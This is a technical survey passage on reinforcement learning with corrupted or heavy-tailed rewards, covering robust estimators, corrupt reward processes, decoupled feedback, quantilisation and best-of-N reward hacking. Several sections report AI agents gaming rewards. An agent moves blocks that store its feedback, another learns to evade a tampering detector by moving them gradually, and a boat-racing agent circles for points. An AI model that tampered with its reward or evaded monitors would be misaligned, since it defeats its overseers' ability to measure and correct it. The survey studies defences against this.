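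In *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) object that an earlier algorithm for many-step problems loses its guarantee when only a small fraction of episodes (complete runs of the task) are corrupted. Its regret bound is of order C√T, where T is the number of episodes and C is the number corrupted. Once C reaches √T, the bound reaches T and guarantees nothing. In a million episodes, that takes only 1,000 corrupted ones, or 0.1%.

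Limiting the fraction of corrupted rewards works better than setting a budget for total corruption when errors are huge but the arms are easy to separate. In the example with X and Y, the median of each arm's rewards is exactly right at ε = 0.02, however large the errors, while a budget that covered those errors would have to grow without limit. A budget suits a single incident or an attacker with limited means, but a fault that nobody has repaired is better described by a fraction.

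### Problems with many steps

In a bandit, an error about one arm affects only the choice between arms. In a many-step problem an action also changes the situation, or *state*, in which the learner acts next, so errors spread. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and arriving in state s′, Q-learning moves its estimate of the action's long-term value, Q(s, a), a small step towards

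r + γ · (highest Q in s′),

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If every reward estimate is too high by e, the long-term values are too high by e/(1−γ), which is 10e at γ = 0.9 and 100e at γ = 0.99.

Maity and Mitra (2024), in *Robust Q-Learning under Corrupted Rewards*, prove that ordinary Q-learning under Huber contamination converges to the values that would be correct if the average observed rewards were the true ones. They show with a small example that these values can be arbitrarily wrong. In one state, the true reward is 1 for going left and −1 for going right. Suppose 1% of the rewards for going left are errors of −299, and 1% of those for going right are errors of 299. The average observed rewards are then −2 for left and 2 for right, so the learner goes right. Larger errors move the learned values further from the correct ones, even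 if ε stays the same.

Their repair is an earlier form of the method already described. It computes a trimmed mean for each state-action pair and applies a second threshold to the result. After T rounds, the error in the estimated values is at most of order 1/√T, ignoring logarithms, plus a term of order √ε/(1−γ) times a bound on the rewards. This holds under strong contamination for ε below 1/16, but it assumes the learner sees a reward for every state-action pair in every round.

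Maity and Mitra's 2026 algorithm does not need that assumption and learns from a single run, in which each step shows the reward of only one pair. The corruption term becomes σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)), where λ is the share of time spent on the least visited pair and σ must now also bound the average rewards. Maity and Mitra also prove that no method can guarantee an error below order σ√ε/(1−γ), even if it sees every pair in every round. The algorithm's dependence on ε is therefore optimal, but its dependence on λ may not be. If the least visited pair comes up in 1% of steps, the corruption term is 100 times the lower bound, ignoring constants.

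These results also avoid the problem of abandoned arms, because the data comes from a fixed strategy that takes every action with some positive probability, whatever the current estimates are. The theorems bound the error in the final value estimates, not the reward lost while learning.

#### Learning from stored data

An offline learner works from a fixed set of records and cannot test anything, so nothing would correct an overly optimistic estimate. Offline methods therefore tend to be pessimistic and subtract a margin for uncertainty from each estimate.

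*Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses trimmed means within a pessimistic method of this kind. It allows true rewards with infinite variance, and an attacker who alters a small share of both the rewards and the recorded changes of state. The paper shows that, given enough data, the learner finds a strategy with the best possible value if the bias from corruption is smaller than the gap in value between actions. The standard analysis adds this bias to the learner's shortfall, which wrongly suggests that corruption always prevents it from finding the best strategy. A bandit learner that only has to choose the right arm can also succeed despite the bias, because errors in its estimates do no harm as long as their order is right.

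#### Policy gradients

Policy gradient methods adjust the probabilities of actions directly. In the version Zhang and colleagues study, the learner uses linear regression to predict the long-term value of each action, then shifts probability towards the actions with high predictions. An adversary who sees everything may alter rewards and state transitions in up to a fraction ε of episodes.

The learner's shortfall grows with the square root of the regression's mean squared error. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, ordinary regression keeps the squared error to order ε, so the shortfall is of order √ε. If false rewards can be any size, the learner needs a filter. The filter fits the regression, finds the direction in which the data points disagree most about the fit, and measures how hard each point pulls in that direction. It then discards the points with the strongest pull and fits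 again, repeating this until the remaining disagreement looks ordinary. This keeps the squared error to order √ε and the shortfall to order ε<sup>1/4</sup>. An episode with a real jackpot would also pull hard, and the filter cannot distinguish it from a corrupted one.

Both results assume that the learner can start episodes in states that cover those the best strategy would visit. Without such starting points, the learner has to explore, and corruption then causes a much larger shortfall, of order d²ε<sup>1/7</sup>, where d is the number of features in the regression.

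The table omits constants from these rates. For Q-learning, the error is in the estimated values, and for policy gradients, it is the shortfall of the learned strategy.

| Method | False rewards | Order of error | At ε = 0.01 | Needs a bound on ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with trimmed means, both versions | Any size | ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.1 | Yes |
| Policy gradient | Between 0 and 1 | ε<sup>1/2</sup> | 0.1 | No |
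| Policy gradient with filter | Any size | ε<sup>1/4</sup> | 0.32 | No |
| Policy gradient with exploration | Bounded | d²ε<sup>1/7</sup> | 0.52d² | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues' own lower bound is of order ε, so better policy gradient methods may exist. Two of the methods don't need ε as an input, but the designer still needs a bound on ε to say how good the learned strategy is.

### Heavy tails and corruption together

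Several results from 2026 reduce what the designer has to know about the true rewards. One version of Maity and Mitra's 2026 algorithm needs no known bound on the true rewards' average or variance, though the variance must be finite. It still needs an upper bound on ε, and it also needs λ.

*Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* goes further and allows infinite variance, but it limits corruption by a budget. In a linear contextual bandit, each option comes with a list of d features, such as the topic and length of an advertisement, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. A 2025 method by Yu and colleagues had handled heavy tails and corruption together in this setting, but it required finite variance and became slower with every round. The 2026 algorithm takes the same time in each round. If only the k-th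 moment of the noise is bounded, with k between 1 and 2, and C is at least 1, its regret is of order

d(T<sup>1/k</sup> + T<sup>(2−k)/(2k)</sup>C),

ignoring logarithms. With k = 2 this is d(√T + C), the familiar additive cost. With heavier tails, each unit of corruption costs more as time goes on. Over a million rounds, the factor on C is 10 for k = 1.5 and 100 for k = 1.2. The algorithm uses a loss function based on Huber's, and for k below 2 its threshold includes this same power of time, which gives false rewards more and more room.

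That bound assumes the designer knows C and the moment bounds. The algorithm can also run without them, and its regret still grows more slowly than T. Neither version helps when a fixed share of rewards contains errors, because C is then proportional to T.

Shibukawa and Ito (2026), in *Prediction with Expert Advice under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, study a learner that sees the results of all K options after every round. Their algorithm achieves the best possible order of regret without knowing either k or the bound on the k-th moment. Algorithms from 2025 can fall short when the variance is infinite because they leave a rare spike out of the update but still let its square inflate their measure of scale, which makes the learner too cautious for many rounds afterwards. The new algorithm adds the smaller of x²/s and |x| to its scale, where x is the size of the new result and s is the current scale,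 so a spike counts only in proportion to its size.

A bandit learner cannot have the same guarantee. Shibukawa and Ito cite a 2024 proof by Genalti and colleagues that, without further assumptions, no bandit algorithm can match the best possible regret unless it knows both k and the moment bound. Even when both are known, seeing only the chosen arm's result raises the lower bound on regret. With 100 arms and finite variance, that bound contains a factor of √100 = 10 for a bandit learner, but only √(log 100), or about 2.1, for a learner that sees every arm's result.

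## Theorems on corruption fixed to particular states

Under random contamination, a learner that keeps trying an arm receives some true rewards among the false ones. The house robot that stands in the shower receives only false rewards there, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor on every visit. Everitt and colleagues prove that a learner with only ordinary rewards can do little about such a fault, but that a second source of information can be enough to overcome it.

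### The corrupt reward decision process

Their model starts from the usual description of a many-step problem, with a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for where each action leads. Each state s has a true reward r between 0 and 1. A *corruption function* C turns true rewards into observed ones, so the learner sees C<sub>s</sub>(r) in state s. C<sub>s</sub>(r) is 1 for every r in the shower and equals r in any uncorrupted state.

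Because the corruption depends only on the state, averaging the rewards from repeated visits to the shower gives the same false 1. The contamination fraction within the shower is 1, which is beyond the breakdown point of any useful estimator. A median across different states would not help either, since there is no reason to expect the shower and the kitchen to have the same true reward.

Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed rewards are always close to true ones, but the assumption fails in their own examples. In one, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned it a high score even though it lost every race.

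### The no-free-lunch theorem

If any corruption function is possible, the observed rewards are useless. The proof compares each possible world with a mirror image of it:

1. Take any world, with true rewards r and a corruption function C.
2. In the mirror world, a state worth r is worth 1 − r instead, and the corruption function is C<sub>s</sub>(1 − x) for a true reward of x.
3. The observed reward in the mirror world is then C<sub>s</sub>(1 − (1 − r)) = C<sub>s</sub>(r), the same as before.
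4. The learner therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it collects an average total of G over t steps in the original world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.
5. Let M be the most and m the least that any strategy could collect in the original world. The most that any strategy could collect in the mirror world is t − m.
6. The learner's regret is M − G in the original world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

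M − m is the regret of the worst possible strategy in the original world. Applying the argument to the world where M − m is largest shows that every learner's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst strategy.

Suppose the shower shows a reward of 1 and the kitchen shows 0.2. In one possible world, the shower's true reward is 0 and the kitchen's reading is correct, so the kitchen is better by 0.2. In another, the shower's reading is correct but the kitchen's true reward is 0.8, so the kitchen is worse by 0.2. A robot that splits its time equally between them loses an average of 0.1 per step in either world, and no use of the readings can guarantee a smaller loss.

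### Why a Bayesian learner can still fail

A designer usually knows something about the faults. Suppose that some states are certainly safe, for example because the robot is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other n states are corrupted. Suppose also that the learner can reach any state and stay there. Finally, suppose that high rewards are plentiful, which Everitt and colleagues define to mean that, for every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the n states have a true reward below δ. Then at least half of these states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth have a true reward of 0.9 or more.

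A Bayesian learner gives every possible world a prior probability, updates these probabilities as it observes rewards, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected true reward. It uses the observed reward only as evidence. Even so, with q = 2 its regret per step can approach 1 − 1/n in the long run.

An example with ten rooms shows why. Their observed rewards are 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. After visiting them all, the learner settles in the room it considers best, say the shower, which shows 1. But it would observe the same rewards if the shower's true reward were 0.1 and the cellar, which shows 0.1, had a true reward of 1. Only two rooms would then be corrupted, and high rewards would still be plentiful. The learner would stay in the shower and receive 0.1 per step instead of 1, so its regret would be 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. With a thousand rooms, the same argument gives a regret of 0.999.

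Distrusting the highest reading doesn't solve the problem. If the learner prefers the kitchen, which shows 0.9, then in another possible world the kitchen and the cellar are the corrupted rooms. The theorem covers every prior except very even ones that never single out one best state.

However, the result is about the worst possible world, while a Bayesian learner aims for the highest average reward. If its prior matches how often each kind of fault occurs, no other strategy gets more reward on average. But a wrong prior may stay wrong, because the robot can't test whether the shower's reading is true.

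### Observing a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns about the shower only while standing in it, where its sensor fails. Everitt and colleagues call feedback *decoupled* if the learner can also find out about a state from another state. For instance, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen what standing in the shower is worth.

In their decoupled model, a learner in one state receives a reading about another state chosen at random, or a blank if that state is not observable from there. A fault belongs to the place where the learner receives the reading. It can falsify everything the robot hears in the shower, but nothing it hears in the kitchen. The learner can then work out a state's true reward if it can observe that state from either

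- at least one safe state, or
- more than 2q states, of which at most q are corrupted.

A reading from a safe state is always correct. With 2q + 1 states, at least q + 1 readings are correct and agree with each other, so they outnumber the q or fewer false ones.

The majority vote has the same limit as the median, whose breakdown point is one half. The median of 2q + 1 readings is the true reward if at most q are false. With only 2q readings, q false ones that agree can force a tie. Unlike in earlier sections, each place counts as one observation, however often the learner returns to it. If q is 3, one reading from each of seven places is enough, but six places may not be enough even with a million readings.

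Fewer places can suffice when their readings agree. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one is corrupted. If the learner is told in both rooms that the first is worth 0 and the second 1, this must be true, because otherwise both rooms would be corrupted. An ordinary learner that sees a 0 in the first room and a 1 in the second can rule out only that the first is worth 1 and the second 0.

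Learning all the true rewards may take a long time. The proof uses a learner that explores at random and bounds its average time by 4D·A<sup>2D</sup>·|S|³ steps, where |S| is the number of states, A the number of actions and D the longest average travel time between two states by the best route. With 25 states, four actions and a D of 5, the bound is about 330 billion steps. A learner that explores less randomly should be much faster, but the theorem guarantees only that regret per step eventually falls to zero.

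The vote also fails if the learner receives the same mistake everywhere. A person who wrongly believes that robots belong in the shower will give the same answer in every room. Everitt and colleagues therefore recommend combining different sources, such as careful evaluations in the lab, stories about human behaviour, and observation of what people do. Observation alone is weaker because a person's choice mostly reveals the value of states the person can easily reach.

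#### Separating the action from the question

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies a similar idea to actions. At each step, the learner draws two actions independently from the same strategy. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

Suppose useful work deserves a rating of 1, while tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever rating the learner receives. A learner that asks about the action it has just taken sees 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead chooses the action it asks about separately from the action it takes, the extra 10 is equally likely to be added to the rating for work or for tampering, and work keeps its average lead of 1. For policy gradients, Uesato and colleagues prove that the average update is the same as it would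 be without tampering, as long as tampering adds the same amount whatever the question. If a fault replaced every rating with the same number, the learner could not tell from the ratings which action was better.

They tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent could move the blocks that stored its feedback. A standard reinforcement learner tampered in 78% of episodes. A policy gradient learner that received ratings of the actions it took tampered in 18%. The decoupled version tampered in 6%, the same rate as an agent that received the true rewards directly. The ratings came from a network trained on the true rewards, so the test didn't show whether people could rate actions well enough.

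Uesato and colleagues also used a trained detector to penalise tampering. The detector caught every case of tampering by an earlier agent, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes. A filter for false rewards that works on old data may therefore fail once a learner can gain reward by evading it.

### Using neighbouring states as evidence

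Similar states can serve as a second source if they have similar true rewards. *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (Mancuso, Kisielewski et al., 2019) assumes that the true rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, which the designer defines. Its algorithm ranks states by how badly their observed rewards break this rule, then marks states as corrupted, starting with the worst, until the remaining states all obey it. If every corrupted state breaks the rule by more than any uncorrupted state does, the algorithm finds exactly the corrupted states.

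In one of their test grids, true rewards rise from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, and two corners falsely show 11. The squares next to those corners show 6 or 7, so the reward changes by 4 or 5 over a distance of 1. The algorithm correctly marks the corners as corrupt, but it would also do so if the 11s were real. The smoothness assumption rules out isolated jackpots in advance, much as assuming normally distributed rewards does.

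### Learning from mostly bad data with a small trusted sample

A majority vote is reliable only if most of the votes are uncorrupted. In *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025) allow each observation to have its own known probability of corruption, and note that estimation is impossible in general if all of these probabilities are at least one half. A few trusted observations can make estimation possible.

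Suppose a fifth of an arm's observed rewards are true and lie near 10, and the rest form four equally large groups near 50, 200, 1000 and 5000. The learner can't tell which of the five groups is the true one, so a single estimate would be a guess, but it can list five candidates. One carefully checked reward of 11 is then enough to pick the group near 10.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this into a general method. False data can shift an estimate only a little if it is close to the true data, and it forms a separate group if it is far away. So if the true data has bounded variance, an algorithm can produce a short list of candidate averages, at least one of which is near the true average. The list's length is of order 1/(1−ε), where ε is the contamination fraction. The number of trusted observations needed to choose from the list grows only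 as the logarithm of its length. *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020) also gives this logarithmic figure. At ε = 0.99 the list has about 100 candidates, and the logarithm of 100 is 4.6, so a handful of trusted observations is enough, up to constant factors.

This works less well for rare jackpots. The guaranteed bound on the error is of order σ√(log(2/(1−ε))/(1−ε)), or about 3.4σ at ε = 0.8. For arm B, which gives a jackpot once in a thousand tries, this could exceed 1,000, although the true average is 10. Five trusted tries of B would also all give 0 in 99.5% of cases, so they could confirm that an ordinary try gives 0 but would hardly ever show whether the 10,000s are real.

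Sometimes the learner should ignore the untrusted data altogether. For rewards within a distance r of zero, Chaudhuri and colleagues show that the best squared error is of order r²(1/N + t²), where N is the number of rewards with a corruption probability of at most t, and the designer chooses t to minimize the sum. With 100 trusted rewards and a million that each have a 20% chance of corruption, using only the trusted rewards gives an error of about 0.1r, while using all of them gives about 0.2r. With only ten trusted rewards, using them alone gives an error of about 0.32r, so it is better to include the million.

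Untrusted data is more useful when the learner must estimate many averages at once, such as the effects of hundreds of features of a state. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) proves that for normally distributed data, a longer list of candidate estimates can make the error arbitrarily small. The number of trusted points needed to choose from that list does not depend on the number of averages.

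Trusted checks also have to cover the right states. If the shower is the only faulty place among a thousand, thirty random checks have a 3% chance of including it. A robot about to settle in the shower needs a check of the shower itself. Mancuso and colleagues similarly suggest that when questions to a supervisor should be used sparingly, the agent should ask about the state whose answer would most reduce the bound on regret.

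### Quantilisation

A learner with no second source can protect itself by not always choosing the highest observed reward. In *quantilisation*, proposed by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an agent ranks ordinary actions by how good they appear and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarises Taylor's work, gives the basic guarantee that picking from the top tenth does at most ten times as much harm on average as picking from all the ordinary actions. This holds because the agent chooses no action more than ten times as often as it would when picking from all of them.

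Everitt and colleagues apply this to corrupted states. Their agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. Suppose no state is known to be safe, at most q of the |S| states are corrupted, and high rewards are plentiful in the sense above. The bound on regret then follows in four steps:

1. At least (1−δ)|S| states have a true reward of δ or more.
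2. In the worst case, the errors add q worthless states to this group. The chance of picking one of them is then at most q/((1−δ)|S|).
3. The average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/((1−δ)|S|)).
4. This is largest when 1 − δ = √(q/|S|), where it equals (1 − √(q/|S|))².

No strategy can earn more than 1 per step, so the regret per step is at most

1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

If 0.1% of the states are corrupted, the bound is about 0.06. With 1,000 states and one faulty shower, δ is 0.968 and the agent picks from at least 32 states. It gives up about 3% by accepting slightly lower rewards and about 3% more because it may pick the shower. With two corrupted states out of 1,000, the bound is 0.087, whereas the Bayesian learner could lose 0.999. The bound rises to 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupted and to 0.53 when 10% are.

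Randomness helps because the faults in these examples are in exactly the states a maximiser seeks out. If faults struck states at random, a maximiser would rarely prefer a faulty one.

#### When the jackpot is unique

The bound depends on having many good states to choose from. Suppose 999 of 1,000 states are worth 0.5 and the last one shows 1, which is either a real jackpot or an error hiding a true reward of 0. If δ is above 0.5, the agent always chooses the last state and loses 0.5 per step if the 1 is false. If δ is 0.5 or less, it chooses that state one time in a thousand and loses almost 0.5 per step if the 1 is real. Tossing a coin between the last state and one of the others would lose an average of 0.25 per step in either case, and no method can guarantee a smaller loss. The formula's 0.06 does not apply here, because it assumes that at most 60% of the states are worth less than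 0.6, and in this example 99.9% are.

A reward of 1000 among rewards of about 10 is an even clearer case. When rewards are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the ordinary ones are all about 0.01, so only one state is near the top. The designer could cap rewards at 12 to make high rewards common again, but the agent would then treat a real jackpot as a reward of 12.

The boat race was much more favourable because circling the lagoon scored only about 20% more than winning. Everitt and colleagues therefore expect that a quantilising agent could give up roughly that much of its score and choose from a wide range of winning strategies.

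According to the forum post *When to use quantilization*, quantilisation gives the best guarantee when the observed reward can hide losses of any size but no gains. If hidden losses cannot exceed some known amount, choosing the highest observed reward also has a guarantee. For example, if a reading of 1000 can be at most 900 too high, the true reward is at least 100, so the learner should prefer it to a guaranteed reward of 20.

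#### Quantilisation in practice

A quantilising agent has to choose among different sources of reward. Suppose one action leads to an uncorrupted state and a hundred actions lead to a corrupted one with a slightly higher observed reward. A learner that adds some randomness to its actions will spend nearly all its time in the corrupted state, while a quantilising agent picks each state half the time. When an agent cannot stay in one state, Everitt and colleagues have it choose among strategies that collect their rewards from separate sets of states. Their procedure evaluates every strategy, which is far too slow for practical use. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a much faster algorithm for a related form of quantilisation in repeated decisions.

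Best-of-N selection can be hedged in a similar way, by spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, stronger selection by an imperfect score first raises the true reward and then lowers it. Spreading the choice reduces this damage. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidates at a time. Without selection, the robots completed 43.8% of tasks safely. Some settings raised this by 8–9 percentage points, but spreading the choice so widely that it was close to random lost most of the gain.

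## Theorems on what one very large reward says about true value

Spreading a choice over several candidates gives up reward whenever the highest score is accurate. How far to trust that score depends on how often true rewards reach such a height and how often errors do. To compare the two, write

U = V + X,

where U is the observed reward, V the true reward and X the error. For now, suppose that X is independent of V.

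### Comparing the two tails

Suppose true rewards are at least 1 and exceed t with probability t<sup>−2</sup>, while errors exceed t with probability 0.01·t<sup>−1.5</sup>. A fault that occurs once in a hundred tries could produce such errors. An observed reward above 100 likely comes from either a large true reward or a large error. The true reward exceeds 100 once in 10,000 tries and the error once in 100,000, so the odds are ten to one that the reward is real, a probability of about 91%.

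Above 10,000, each explanation has a chance of one in 100 million, so the odds are even. Above a million, errors are ten times as common as true rewards, and the probability that the reward is real falls to about 9%. In general the odds are 100/√t to one. (For a reward of exactly t, one compares densities instead, which gives 93%, 57% and 12%.)

This calculation ignores the possibility that a moderate true reward and a moderate error add up to 100, which is safe with heavy tails. The chance that both exceed 50 is about one in 90 million, roughly ten thousand times smaller than the chance that either one exceeds 100 by itself. But if V and X are both standard normal and add up to 10, a split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0. Exponential tails are the borderline case, where every split is equally likely. So an extreme reward is usually either mostly real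 or mostly error when the tails are heavy, and usually a mix of both when they are light.

A huge reward can be valuable on average even if it is unlikely to be real. In the example, this is because true rewards above t average 2t. The table compares this example with one that has the same errors but a lighter tail, t<sup>−3</sup>, for true rewards.

| Observed reward above | Real, if value tail is t<sup>−2</sup> | Average true reward | Real, if value tail is t<sup>−3</sup> | Average true reward |
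|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 182 | 9% | 15 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 3.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 9% | 182,000 | 0.00001% | 1.65 |

With the heavier value tail, a reward above a million is probably false, but a learner that maximises the average should still prefer it to a guaranteed 100,000. With the lighter tail, the average true reward falls back towards 1.5, the average over all tries.

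### When selection stops helping

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove two general theorems about keeping only outcomes whose observed reward is at least t, as t grows. Both assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite average. In the first, selection ends up achieving nothing. The average true reward of the selected outcomes returns to the overall average if

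- X is *subexponential*, which means that for large x, the sum of two independent errors exceeds x about twice as often as a single error does
- t<sup>p</sup>·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to 0 for some p greater than 1.

The first condition means that a large sum is due to one large term. The factor of two appears because either term could be the large one. The second condition requires the value tail to be lighter than the error tail by more than a factor of t. The t<sup>−3</sup> example meets it, but the t<sup>−2</sup> example does not, because its tails differ only by a factor of √t. Errors can therefore outnumber real jackpots among the highest rewards without making selection useless.

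The proof divides the outcomes with a high observed reward according to the size of V. The second condition makes very large values of V too rare to matter, and combinations of moderate V and moderate X are rare for the reason above. Very negative values of V would need even larger errors to reach a high reward. This leaves ordinary values of V, and selection barely changes their relative frequencies. In the example, an outcome with V = 10 needs an error of 9,990 to reach 10,000, while one with V = 0 needs an error of 10,000. Errors above 9,990 are only 0.15% more common than errors above 10,000, so the outcome with V = 10 gains almost no advantage.

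In the second theorem, the average true reward of the selected outcomes grows without limit if V has no upper bound and P(X > t+1)/P(X > t) goes to 0 as t grows. Normal errors meet the condition on the ratio. An outcome with V = 1 needs a standard normal error of only 9 to reach 10, and errors above 9 are about 15,000 times as common as errors above 10. Neither theorem covers exponential errors, because their ratio stays constant.

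Kwa and colleagues call the first result *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The name can mislead, since the outcome is no worse than with no selection. Independent errors guarantee this, because a higher true reward always makes the threshold easier to reach.

#### Penalties for moving away from a starting model

Developers who train language models on human ratings usually penalize the model for moving away from its original version, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if observed rewards are heavy-tailed, some strategy can achieve an arbitrarily high average observed reward with an arbitrarily small divergence by making extreme rewards slightly more common.

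In the t<sup>−3</sup> example, observed rewards above a million occur once in 100 billion tries. A model that produces them once in 10,000 tries and otherwise behaves as before has a divergence of only about 0.0015. Its average observed reward rises by about 300, while its average true reward hardly changes. The theorem shows only that such strategies exist, but training may not find them.

If V and X are independent and both have light tails, the penalty works much better. The best strategy under a penalty of weight w multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor proportional to e<sup>U/w</sup>, which is the product of e<sup>V/w</sup> and e<sup>X/w</sup>. The second factor doesn't change the distribution of V, so reducing w raises the average true reward. If V is unbounded, this average can become arbitrarily large.

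Bounding the reward also prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but Kwa and colleagues warn against doing so where true value is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading program with clipped rewards would have no incentive to account for huge gains or losses.

### Conflict between prior and data

Bayesian statisticians studied a similar problem decades earlier. Suppose a learner's prior for an arm's true reward is normal, with mean 10 and standard deviation 1, and it then observes a reward of 1000. If it assumes normal errors with the same standard deviation, its new estimate is 505, halfway between the two. The standard deviation of this estimate is only 0.71, although neither the prior nor the observation supports a value near 505.

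In 1973 Philip Dawid found conditions under which a learner instead comes to ignore an observation as it moves further from everything else, and in 1979 Anthony O'Hagan gave conditions that are easier to check. The result depends on whether the prior or the error distribution has the heavier tail. If the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, whose tail falls like t<sup>−3</sup>, instead of a normal distribution, the estimate is 10.004. If the prior has the heavy tail instead and the errors are normal, the estimate is 999.996.

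If both have the same heavy tail, the estimate is again 505, but the learner now assigns equal probability to a true reward near 10 and one near 1000, and very little to 505 itself. Acting on the average would ignore that a check could show which of the two is right.

*Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (Gagnon, 2025) extends this line of work, known as *resolution of conflict*, with a simpler proof for regression. In a small demonstration with 20 data points, making one observation more and more extreme kept changing the fitted slope under normal errors but not under Student's t errors. The heavy-tailed model has the usual loss of accuracy on clean data and also takes more computation.

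These guarantees depend on which number is wrong. *On Asymptotic Outlier Rejection in Bayesian Mixed Poisson Regression Models* (Pia and Vanhatalo, 2026) proves that models that predict counts from other measurements can fail when one of those inputs is infinitely large, even if they ignore an infinitely large count. The model then becomes almost certain that this input has no effect. The real-data example is a polar bear survey with one corrupted satellite image. A learner that predicts rewards from features could likewise cope with a false reward but not with a false feature.

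### Three cases for bounded true rewards

The true reward often has a ceiling. For instance, an answer to a mathematics problem may be worth 1 if right and 0 if wrong, while an imperfect grader's score can be any number. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) shows what an extreme score implies about the true reward in this case.

A score of s needs an error of s if the true reward is 0, but only s − v if it is v. If p is the density of the errors, the score is p(s−v)/p(s) times as likely under the second explanation. Now define the slope

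ψ(t) = −d/dt log p(t).

The ratio equals the exponential of the area under ψ between s−v and s. If ψ approaches a limit λ at large errors, the ratio approaches e<sup>λv</sup>. There are three cases:

- With normal errors, ψ grows without limit, and the average true reward at extreme scores approaches the maximum.
- With Laplace errors, whose density falls exponentially on both sides, ψ is constant. The average true reward levels off between the overall average and the maximum.
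- With heavier errors, such as Student's t, ψ falls to 0, and the average true reward returns to the overall average.

This slope is also the ψ-function of an M-estimator. Maximum likelihood estimates a fixed true reward θ from repeated observations x by maximising Σ log p(x−θ). Setting the derivative to zero gives Σψ(x−θ) = 0. Normal errors give the ψ of the mean, Laplace errors give that of the median, and Student's t errors give one that falls towards zero for distant observations, much like the biweight's. Therefore, when the errors are of the kind that makes an extreme score uninformative, the right estimator is one that ignores distant observations.

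The table shows the probability that an answer is right when half of all answers are right and the errors have a scale of 1.

| Errors | Score of 2 | Score of 10 | Score of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 82% | 99.99% | Almost 100% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student's t, three degrees of freedom | 75% | 60% | 51% |

With Student's t errors, best-of-N therefore works best at a finite N. For this setting, Gui and colleagues calculate the best N as 5 for one degree of freedom, 11 for three and 22–24 for five. Beyond that, adding candidates pushes the winning score into a range where it is weaker evidence of true value. With three degrees of freedom and large N, each eightfold increase in N roughly halves the remaining advantage over a random choice.

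Even a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors eventually has this effect. If a fraction ε of the errors come from a heavy-tailed distribution and the rest are normal, almost all sufficiently extreme scores come from the heavy-tailed errors, however small ε is. But for true rewards between 0 and 1, these errors change the average result of best-of-N by at most Nε. With ε = 0.0001, that is at most one percentage point for 100 candidates, which a test could easily miss. With a million candidates, about a hundred would have heavy-tailed errors, and one of them could easily have the highest score. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that good results up to some N never rule out a later decline.

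### When bad answers have larger errors

Normal errors are no longer harmless if their standard deviation σ depends on the true reward. The logarithm of a normal density at a score of s contains the term −s²/(2σ²), while the true reward otherwise affects only terms that grow no faster than s. At extreme scores, σ therefore matters more than the true reward. Gui and colleagues prove that if one level of true reward has the largest σ, best-of-N ends up choosing answers at that level as N grows, even if it is the lowest level.

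Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate when this starts to matter. Suppose the scores of right answers are normal with average μ<sub>c</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>c</sub>, and those of wrong answers have average μ<sub>w</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>w</sub>. Right answers score higher on average, but wrong answers vary more. The largest of n normal values is roughly √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average, so the two largest scores are about equal when

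μ<sub>c</sub> + σ<sub>c</sub>√(2 log n) = μ<sub>w</sub> + σ<sub>w</sub>√(2 log n).

Solving for n gives the crossover number of candidates:

n* = exp((μ<sub>c</sub> − μ<sub>w</sub>)² / (2(σ<sub>w</sub> − σ<sub>c</sub>)²)).

If right answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.25, then n* = e<sup>8</sup>, or about 2,980. n* is very sensitive to the spread of the wrong answers, dropping to about 7 if their standard deviation is 1.5 and rising to about 270,000 if it is 1.2.

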